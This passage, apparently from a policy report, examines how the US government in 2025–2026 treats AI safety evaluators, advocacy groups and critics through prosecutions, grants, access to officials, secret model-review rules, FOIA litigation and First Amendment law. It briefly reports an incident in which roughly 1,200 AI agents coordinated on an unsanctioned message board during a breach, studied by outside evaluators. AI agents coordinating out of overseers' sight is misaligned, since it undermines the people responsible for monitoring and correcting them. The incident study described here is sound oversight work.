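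One group on the Post's list already faces prosecution. In April 2026 a grand jury indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center, an Alabama civil rights group that tracks extremists. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, it was the administration's first criminal case against a nonprofit. Prosecutors say the center raised money to "dismantle" violent groups while paying more than $3 million to informants inside them, including some leaders. They also say it deceived its banks by using shell entities to hide the payments.

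The center has pleaded not guilty to 11 counts of wire fraud, bank fraud and conspiracy to launder money. It argues that its informants saved lives, and its lawyers say it shared intelligence with the FBI. Donors might still object to paying a neo-Nazi, and a good cause would not justify misleading a bank. But the Justice Department had closed an earlier investigation without charges and revived it in 2025. After the indictment, Trump claimed that the center had funded the 2017 white nationalist rally in Charlottesville "to make me look bad".

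Bishop (2026) reports in *SPLC Bid To Get Charges Tossed As Vindictive Falls Short* that on August 7 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against the Southern Poverty Law Center as vindictive because the center had not shown the necessary animus. A president's public hostility evidently did not meet that standard. CBS News' *Southern Poverty Law Center alleges DOJ is treating star witness* reports that in October the defense asked permission to subpoena a former informant who, it says, had sent prosecutors 162 pages of slides suggesting charges and witnesses. The trial is due to start in February 2027, according to American Greatness' *SPLC Intel Chief Secretly Married Founder Of Neo-Confederate Group* (2026).

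The government also wants to seize the money and property connected with the alleged crimes, which could bankrupt the center. The case does not concern AI, and AI groups are not known for paying informants. But a hostile prosecutor could apply the theory of donor fraud to a charity that raised money for technical research and spent it on a political campaign.

### The request about data centers

The closest thing to a tax case about AI is a request from two Republican House chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar. On September 22, 2026, they asked Bessent and Bisignano to investigate whether tax-exempt groups with Chinese ties had helped fund opposition to American data centers. The chairmen were already pursuing the network funded by Neville Roy Singham. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* reports that they now also wanted to know whether donor-advised funds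 had hidden foreign-directed money, and that Moolenaar thought violators should lose their tax exemptions.

The chairmen warned against letting an adversary use the tax code to "harm an emerging American industry". Secret foreign funding would be a legitimate concern in any campaign, but harming an industry isn't a tax offence. A charity can lawfully cost data-center developers billions of dollars by persuading a county to reject their projects. The letter is a request concerning far-left organizations, not an IRS decision, and it doesn't show that the IRS has examined anyone for opposing AI.

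### Federal research money

The government has changed its research grants more openly than its tax enforcement. In February 2025 Trump claimed in a memo to all agencies that many nonprofits were using public money to undermine American interests. In April the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, said it would not fund research aimed at combating misinformation if the work could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. It canceled hundreds of grants, including many on misinformation or diversity. An August order gave political appointees a role in reviewing new grants and required awards to advance the president's priorities.

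In March 2025 NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, sent a revised research agreement to members of its AI safety consortium, which include METR. WIRED reported that the new version dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills NIST wanted from members, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". Membership gives outside researchers a way to work with the government on testing, though it isn't a grant.

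Technical safety research did better than those edits suggested. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal work on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them robust against attack, with NSF among the agencies involved. It also directed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Researchers studying how to keep AI systems under human control could therefore find support in the plan, but those studying whether the systems treat racial groups fairly had reason to worry.

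Any government has to choose which subjects to fund, but the NSF rule also depends on the purpose of the work. A project meant to reduce misinformation could fail the test, while one meant to show that fears of misinformation are exaggerated would pass. NIST's replacement of fairness with "ideological bias" is similar, since both terms concern prejudice in AI systems but appeal to different political camps. Neither rule mentions a researcher's opinion on whether frontier AI development should slow down.

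Universities have more to lose than the independent institutes. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected demands that included a review of the political views of its students and faculty. A computer scientist there could have lost a grant even if they had never written about AI policy.

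## Access to officials in the United States

AI companies have better access to the Trump administration than the groups that criticize them. They also have more money, more lobbyists and information that officials need, which could explain much of the gap even if officials had no opinion of the critics. One candidate for director of the government's AI testing center does seem to have lost the post because of his ties to Anthropic, which is an AI company rather than a civil society group.

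### From a meeting to a government post

Access can mean a meeting, a chance to testify or comment, a seat on an advisory body, or a job in government. Officials have more reason to be selective about jobs than about meetings, because a meeting takes only half an hour and a job gives an outsider some of the officials' power.

Public records show little about which groups are denied access to officials. Federal lobbying reports name the client, the lobbyists, the issues and the chamber or agency they contacted, but they don't list the meetings that officials refused. A hearing's witness list likewise omits everyone the committee chose not to invite. A claim that officials disfavour a group depends on those refusals and on whether officials gave comparable groups access.

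Events in the first week of June 2026 show how hard it is to judge access to officials from public evidence. *An 'intel operation' against liberal nonprofits* (Wendler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman met key legislators on Capitol Hill on June 3. The next day Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would require top AI companies to plan for catastrophic risks. It would also override state rules on AI developers, though states could resume regulating advanced AI after three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation and The Alliance for Secure AI quickly criticized the override. This sequence could suggest that OpenAI had access the two groups lacked, but the sponsors may well have consulted the groups beforehand, since a group can give advice in private and still criticize the result in public.

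Anyone can file a public comment. The White House received more than 10,000 responses when it asked for views on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. An evaluator can file a comment as easily as OpenAI can, but senior officials may not read it.

Advisory seats are scarcer. METR belongs to the NIST consortium, which also includes AI companies, and this suggests there is no general ban on evaluators. Critics are less likely to get a seat on the president's council of science advisers, because David Sacks co-chairs it and would probably not welcome a member from a network he has accused of spreading propaganda.

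### What companies bring to a meeting

Anthropic's dealings with the White House in 2026 show how much information can help a group gain access to officials. The administration had designated the company a supply chain risk and, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put it, had wanted it "ripped out of the federal government". Then Anthropic built Mythos, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what the model could do to the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen communication with the company. She was due to meet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in mid-April, according to Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

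Two months later, the White House restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to talk to officials (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, 2026). Officials distrusted the company but kept meeting with it because it had built the systems that worried them. An outside evaluator can offer similar firsthand knowledge only of models that a company has let it test, and a protest group can't offer any.

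Members of Congress need electoral support as well as policy information, and they favor visitors who bring either, according to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying. The effect of money alone is hard to measure because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them and might have met them without a donation.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked for meetings with 191 House members or their staff. The House members all belonged to the same party, and none had cosponsored a bill to ban a certain chemical. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to attend.

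The researchers grouped similar offices in threes and randomly picked one from each group. CREDO's email to that office described the visitors as "active political donors", while its emails to the other two called them "concerned constituents". The requests were otherwise the same, and neither version claimed that the visitors had given to the politician being contacted. CREDO sent only one reminder to offices that didn't answer.

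| Who the office made available | Told "constituents" (127 offices) | Told "donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including those two | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Visitors known to be donors didn't get more meetings, but they met with more senior people. The percentages in the top row represent only eight offices in one group and three in the other, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, Kalla and Broockman calculate that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference in senior access. They acknowledge that some offices may have taken the mention of donors as a sign that CREDO cared more about the bill. The experiment provides little evidence about votes or policy. Only nine of the legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, at equal rates in the two groups.

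In a different kind of experiment, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five states handled public-records requests and found no evidence that donors fared better (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). This is compatible with the earlier result, because public-records law entitles everyone to an answer, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet.

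Money alone could explain why an AI company's lobbyist meets a senator's chief of staff while a policy institute's researcher meets a junior aide. The institute would have a much stronger complaint if the chief of staff had met a nonprofit that wanted faster AI development, was the same size as the institute, and had no more money to give.

Small nonprofits can reach the White House. The Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog with just over 30 employees, has spent months briefing senior officials on liberal nonprofits, according to Wendler. Its president, Scott Walter, called it "the intel operation for the conservative movement as a whole". The White House responded that the administration regularly meets with a variety of organizations. The center had research that officials wanted, but its politics probably helped too. It works on a different subject from an AI policy institute,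 so the comparison is imperfect, but its example shows that an organization doesn't need a company's wealth to get a meeting.

### Who wrote the White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29 was Mark Zuckerberg's idea. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation the Meta chief executive had the week before with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), they discussed concerns about AI regulation.

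Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives before a White House lunch. Huang gathered support for the draft, and two people told Politico that he and administration officials had helped shape it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Zuckerberg and Huang, the two executives most involved, had both played down the danger earlier that month.

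Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Palantir's Alex Karp among the lunch guests whose companies didn't sign. Johnson and cabinet officials also attended, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. None of the people these reports name as shaping the text came from an evaluator, a policy institute or a campaign group.

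Companies write their own voluntary commitments because nobody else can make promises for them. But officials helped with this text, and Trump presented it as the country's answer to a series of safety failures. He could have asked an outside evaluator whether the proposed audits would detect problems. No evaluator is on record as having asked to take part, so there is no recorded refusal to assess.

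Critics still got the outside audits they had wanted, and the accord mentions possible future laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Access still matters because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, and unless they invite others, the companies will decide among themselves what a good audit looks like. Trump said he was considering a ten-member oversight committee, but he didn't name any members that day.

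### The director's job at the testing center

In April 2026 the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that he was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else, Chris Fall. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction, but didn't mention Anthropic.

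If SAN is right about the reason, Burns lost a government post because of an affiliation. There are several possible explanations for why the affiliation mattered:

- The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, so a former employee may have seemed disloyal or simply awkward.
- The center tests Anthropic's models, so officials may have feared a conflict of interest. But that concern would apply to OpenAI too, and it was obvious when they chose him.
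- Some officials associate Anthropic with effective altruism and may have thought Burns shared that outlook.

The timing complicates the first explanation. Burns's removal became public on April 23, six days after Fortune reported Wiles's planned meeting with Amodei. On April 29, Axios reported that the White House was working on a way to bring Anthropic's models back into federal agencies. The administration was repairing its relationship with the company at about the time it rejected the company's former employee. Officials may have wanted different things, and Burns's offer suggests that somebody in government did not object to his background.

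Fall was also a conventional choice, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned within three months. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on July 20 that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would serve as acting head. The center has had trouble keeping leaders whether or not they had a connection to Anthropic.

The Biden administration had been more willing to hire from the AI safety community. In 2024 it appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the center's predecessor. Christiano had founded the research organization from which METR grew. A president may prefer people who share his approach, particularly for policy jobs, so a change in hiring after an election isn't necessarily improper. The Burns case is more troubling because he had already been chosen for the job. It may make other safety researchers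 reluctant to apply, since Anthropic employs many people in their field. But it doesn't show that he would have lost the job if he had worked for an independent evaluator or a policy institute.

### A closed briefing in the Senate

Critics have found members of Congress more willing to listen, at least among Democrats and their allies. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Senator Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to a private briefing on the dangers of AI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, named three expected speakers: the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had just examined a leading company's failures in the Hugging Face breach.

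After the September 16 briefing, Hinton told reporters that Congress had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Because it was not a formal hearing, the briefing produced no transcript or sworn testimony, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026). Any senator can organize a briefing, but a committee hearing requires the support of people with more power and is harder for companies to ignore.

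Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. The others may have been avoiding Sanders, who wants to pause AI development, rather than his guests. Two other Republicans, Senate majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, were discussing AI legislation with Democrats, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), which relayed NBC's reporting. Cruz hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic risks. Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a bill meant to keep AI agents under human control, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected.

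Speaking at such events can have negative consequences. Senator Tom Cotton complained about an earlier Sanders panel when he asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence. Nobody has reported similar consequences for the September speakers.

### State legislatures

Advocates have sometimes had more influence on state governments than on the federal government. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which often involves helping to write the text and find votes. Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, the frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. As sponsors, the groups helped shape the law, and companies had to respond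 to their proposal.

New York and Illinois also have their own laws. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that state laws, including those two and California's, will remain the standard companies must meet, because a Democratic Congress is much less likely to override them. If federal preemption barred states from regulating frontier AI, advocates could no longer turn to the legislatures where they have had some success and would have to compete for influence in Washington, where the companies are strongest.

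### What the midterm elections change

By the afternoon after the November 2026 elections, Democrats had won 237 House seats, more than the 218 needed for a majority, and 54 Senate seats, including those of allied independents. Murray and Miranda's *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises* took these figures from AP while counting continued. When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will set committee agendas and choose most witnesses. People who briefed Sanders's colleagues in private could then testify in public, and committees could subpoena company records that evaluators have been unable to get.

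Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, supports enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. The National Law Review reports that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

Passing laws will remain difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House, as Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) explains. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability.

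After the midterm elections, Trump will still decide whom to invite to the White House, and his Commerce Department will still choose the testing center's director. Testifying before a Democratic-led committee would give evaluators a larger audience, but it could also make them look partisan to an administration whose cooperation they need.

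## Access to information about frontier systems

Outsiders who want to judge a frontier AI system depend on information held by AI companies and the federal government, and in 2026 the government released less of it. In June officials told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its assessments, and the White House has since kept its rules for reviewing new models secret. The secrecy hinders the industry's critics, but it also keeps information from smaller AI companies, members of Congress and some pro-technology think tanks.

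### What outsiders need and who holds it

| Information | Who controls it | How an outsider might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The company that built the model | The company publishes them or lets an evaluator run its own tests |
| Incident reports | The company, and any state agency it must notify | The company's own account, an invited investigation or a congressional inquiry |
| Access to the model | The company, within limits set by export controls | A public account or a research agreement |
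| The government's assessments | The testing center and the security agencies | Official publication or a freedom-of-information request |

Anyone with a public account can test how a released model behaves. They can't see unreleased models or the records of what a company's agents did during internal tests, which matter most after an accident. METR and Redwood Research, in their study of the Hugging Face breach, used about 1,300 agent transcripts to work out how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. They could do this only because OpenAI had invited them and supplied the records. A company can shut out an evaluator after a critical report without any government involvement.

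The government now also has some control over the timing of access, because companies that join its voluntary review give officials a new model up to 30 days before anyone else. If "anyone else" includes evaluators, a group like METR would have less time to test a model before its release.

### The testing center stops publishing

The center, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), used to publish some of its assessments, including two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026. In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. The center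 kept testing models internally. The White House also had it take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

Officials had a security reason for stopping some of the reports, because a detailed assessment of a model like Anthropic's Mythos might help attackers. But the people who spoke to the Journal also described a struggle inside the administration, where some officials thought Cairncross wanted more say over testing. OpenAI was among the companies that wanted to preserve the center's role. None of this suggests that officials stopped the reports to hurt outside critics.

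Republican senator Ted Budd also objected. On June 26 he wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He accepted the need for secrecy about some threats but argued that open findings help other researchers. He also pointed out that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers.

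AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center was still not publishing in November. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current employees, told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and money. The center's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the center.

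The center answers to the commerce secretary, who works for the president, so it was never independent of him in the way METR is. Still, a published report lets outsiders notice if a conclusion doesn't follow from the tests. Without publication, they would have to rely on a leak to learn that the White House had changed a finding, and no such leak has become public.

### Protect Democracy's suit

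The White House finished its review framework around August 1, and officials went over it with technology companies on August 4. That day, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that there were no plans to make it public. The framework covers how companies submit models for review and how "trusted partners" get early access to them.

Three days later the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to the cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text and legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through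 which companies and the government share information about software vulnerabilities.

The cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked the group to send its request another way, and the other two agencies missed the deadline for deciding whether to expedite it. On September 1 the group sued all four. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the executive branch has built a secret regulatory regime without identifying a law that authorizes it.

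The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government nevertheless refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld:

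| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

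### The exemptions and what a requester can do

- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. The government says that releasing the records could gravely damage national security. But in August an unnamed White House official, quoted in the complaint, implied that the framework was unclassified and said this didn't oblige the administration to share it widely. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) adds that the executive order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking that decides which models count as "covered". Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter conditions, but they would have to explain why this one needed it.
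- Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps secret. The government relies on a 2015 law that shields cyber-threat information companies share with it. It is hard to see how this would cover every line of a framework that officials wrote themselves.
- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The government says it drew the names of trusted partners from AI companies' confidential customer lists. That is a plausible reason to withhold them, since a company wouldn't want rivals to see its customers. It also prevents outsiders from learning whether any independent evaluator is on the list.
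- Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president. This is a strong argument for withholding a draft order but a weaker one for withholding finished rules, especially after officials have shown them to companies.

A requester can improve its chances by asking for a narrow set of records, a fee waiver and fast handling. It can also ask the agency to release the parts of a document that aren't exempt, and to list each record it withholds and why. Protect Democracy did all of this. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. In court the agency must justify what it withholds, and the judge can read the records privately. Protect Democracy could also challenge the search, because it asked for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation and the government's list includes no such record.

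A successful FOIA lawsuit might still come too late, because the administration may have replaced the review rules by the time a judge orders their release. Until then, each new model goes through the review under rules the public can't read. FOIA also covers only federal agencies' records, so it can't force a company to release its tests, and results that a company gives to the testing center may be protected as confidential business information.

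### Testing without permission

Researchers can sometimes do without official records by testing a model themselves, but some methods carry legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer and lets companies sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, when it held that someone who is allowed to see information doesn't violate it merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy is about finding security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests whether a model deceives its users. Companies can also still sue researchers or close their accounts.

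Section 1201 of copyright law, which bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, worried researchers too. In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy, and the Librarian of Congress followed its advice. The office acknowledged the value of the research but concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201, and that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to help. The government reconsiders such exemptions every three years, so the next decisions are due in 2027.

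That reasoning supports a proposal by Shayne Longpre and other researchers, made the same year, that AI companies offer a safe harbour. A company would promise not to sue researchers who followed agreed rules and not to suspend their accounts. This would help a university team that fears losing its accounts halfway through a study, but it wouldn't give the team access to an unreleased model. A company could also withdraw a voluntary promise unless Congress or a state made it law.

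The government can also cut off access directly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an order concerning two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Indian Express reports that the order cited national security and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, so American users lost it too. The company first restored Mythos 5 to trusted partners that government agencies had chosen, and the department lifted all the restrictions on June 30.

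For about two and a half weeks, independent researchers couldn't count on being able to test two of the most capable models available. A nationality rule is especially hard on research groups because many employ foreigners, including U.S. residents. But the order applied to everyone, and its immediate target was a company. That month, OpenAI also agreed, at the government's request, to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. Evaluators left off the list had no public criteria to meet and no obvious way to contest their exclusion.

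### The FTC and METR

Outsiders can face demands for information as well as refusals to provide it. On September 30, Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating AI companies. Their headline listed METR, an evaluator, alongside the two companies, which made METR look like a target.

In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that subpoenas to "third-party organizations" would follow. The article doesn't name those organizations, and it isn't publicly known whether METR has received a demand.

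METR looks more like a witness than a target. The FTC wants documents about safety incidents, and METR had just investigated the largest one, a breach. That is reason enough for investigators to want its records, whatever they think of its views. METR also sells no AI product to consumers, and the FTC's consumer protection powers generally don't cover genuine nonprofits.

A demand could still damage METR's work. Companies share sensitive material with evaluators on the understanding that it stays private, and they might give the next evaluator less if the FTC obtained METR's notes. METR would also have to pay lawyers from its donations. The scope of any demand would help show its purpose. A request limited to the Hugging Face transcripts would fit the investigation, but one for METR's donor lists or its contacts with advocacy groups would be hard to explain as consumer protection.

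### What state laws make companies disclose

States, by contrast, have begun to require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. The report must also describe any role outside evaluators played. Developers must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has its own law, SB 315, and the European Union's AI Act imposes separate duties.

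These laws give more information to officials than to outsiders. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so the public will get only an anonymized annual summary. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. An evaluator could use the published documents to check whether a company kept its promises, but couldn't demand access to the model or the raw test results.

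xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, is challenging in court another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a general description of their training data. The company argues, among other things, that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), which opposes the suit, argues that the law works like an ingredient label and doesn't require developers to reveal trade secrets. It also notes that outsiders found child sexual abuse material in a widely used training dataset only because they could inspect it.

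The trial court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act, while a ruling on its trade-secret argument would threaten them less. In this case, a state government is defending outsiders' access to information that a company's lawsuit could take away.

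### Whether the secrecy falls on everyone

The most charitable explanation for the federal government's conduct is that it is protecting security and treats all outsiders alike. There is good evidence that it treats outsiders alike. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the framework's details, which excludes other companies, policymakers, American allies and researchers. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes frustration among smaller AI labs.

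The objectors also include people who can't easily be called opponents of AI. The Daily Signal quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, who accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but saw no good reason "to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation had to file a FOIA request for the framework, as Protect Democracy did. If the White House had shared it with his think tank but refused Protect Democracy, that would have been evidence of disfavour.

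Security explains only part of what the government withheld. It is a good reason to hide how a model performs at cyberattacks or which software flaws it found, but a poor reason to hide which law authorizes the program. Officials also defended the secrecy by saying that the framework was still evolving, but companies still had to decide whether to join. A law firm's note on Mondaq suggests that refusing might be risky enough to make participation nearly mandatory in practice.

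Unequal treatment would be easiest to hide in the list of trusted partners. The government could be excluding evaluators for their views, for weak security or because nobody proposed them, and outsiders can't compare those who got in with those who didn't. Naming the types of organization on the list, without naming any company's customers, would help outsiders begin to work out the reasons. If the testing center starts publishing again, its choice of models will also be informative, since reports only on Chinese models would leave Americans without a public government assessment of US systems.

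## What American courts allow and forbid

American officials may criticize a group as harshly as they like, but the First Amendment forbids them to punish it for its views. A group that sues usually has to prove that it was punished for its views, which is difficult. In 2025 and 2026, courts applied these rules in disputes involving a media watchdog, an AI company and a campaigner against online hate. The same rules would apply to a group that campaigns against frontier AI, though none of these three does.

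### The retaliation test

In American law, retaliation is an adverse government act that an official takes because of protected speech or association. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, lists what a plaintiff must prove:

1. The plaintiff engaged in activity that the Constitution protects.
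2. The official's act would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing that activity.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motive for the act.

If the plaintiff proves all of this, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Showing that it could have done so isn't enough.

The First Amendment protects reports, lobbying, donations and lawful marches, but generally not blocking an entrance. A group can win a retaliation claim even if it kept speaking, because the test is whether the government's action would deter an ordinary speaker. An audit or a canceled grant may qualify as an adverse act, but an insult usually doesn't. In *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a college board hadn't violated an elected member's First Amendment rights by formally censuring him.

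Courts usually have to infer a retaliatory motive from the timing of the government's action, officials' statements, and whether the officials' explanation fits the facts. A group claiming retaliation doesn't strictly have to prove that officials treated a comparable group better, though such proof helps.

A protester's claim that an arrest was retaliatory normally fails if police had probable cause, unless the protester has evidence that police usually don't arrest other people for the same conduct. A Stop AI member who sued over an arrest at a locked door would need that kind of evidence.

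### Criticism and coercion

The leading case on official pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the NRA, the gun-rights group. According to the NRA, she also privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Vullo was free to condemn the NRA but that, if the NRA's allegations were true, she violated the First Amendment by using her power over insurers to make them punish it.

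To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words, her power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. David Sacks's post about Humans First looks like permitted criticism, because it didn't threaten anyone who dealt with the group. But if a Commerce Department official warned a signatory of the White House accord that hiring METR as an auditor would put its export licenses at risk, METR might have a claim, even though the official had threatened only the company.

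### Donor lists

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state demanded the names of the civil rights group's local members. Members had lost their jobs and faced threats because of earlier disclosures, and the Supreme Court held that the group could keep the names private. *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) extended this protection to a routine filing rule. California had required charities to give its attorney general the names of their major donors, although his office rarely used the lists to detect fraud. The court struck down the rule because the state had not tailored it narrowly to an important need. The decision did not change a separate federal rule that requires charities to report large donors to the IRS.

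In April 2026 the court made it easier to challenge such demands early. New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, an anti-abortion group. Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that he wanted donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and workplaces so the state could ask a sample of donors whether the group had misled them. This was a plausible way to investigate fraud, but the justices unanimously held that the demand itself injured the group because it would deter donors, as Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. (The case took the name of Platkin's successor.) The group could therefore sue in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce the subpoena. The ruling did not settle whether the subpoena was lawful, and the case returned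 to the district court.

The names of the largest AI safety donors, such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are already public. Privacy matters more to an engineer at an AI company who gives $500 to a pause campaign, particularly if the state wants to know where donors work.

Conservative groups won most of these precedents, often against Democratic officials, but groups with other politics can rely on them too. The American Civil Liberties Union represented the NRA in *Vullo* and backed First Choice even though it supports abortion rights.

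### The watchdog and the trade commission

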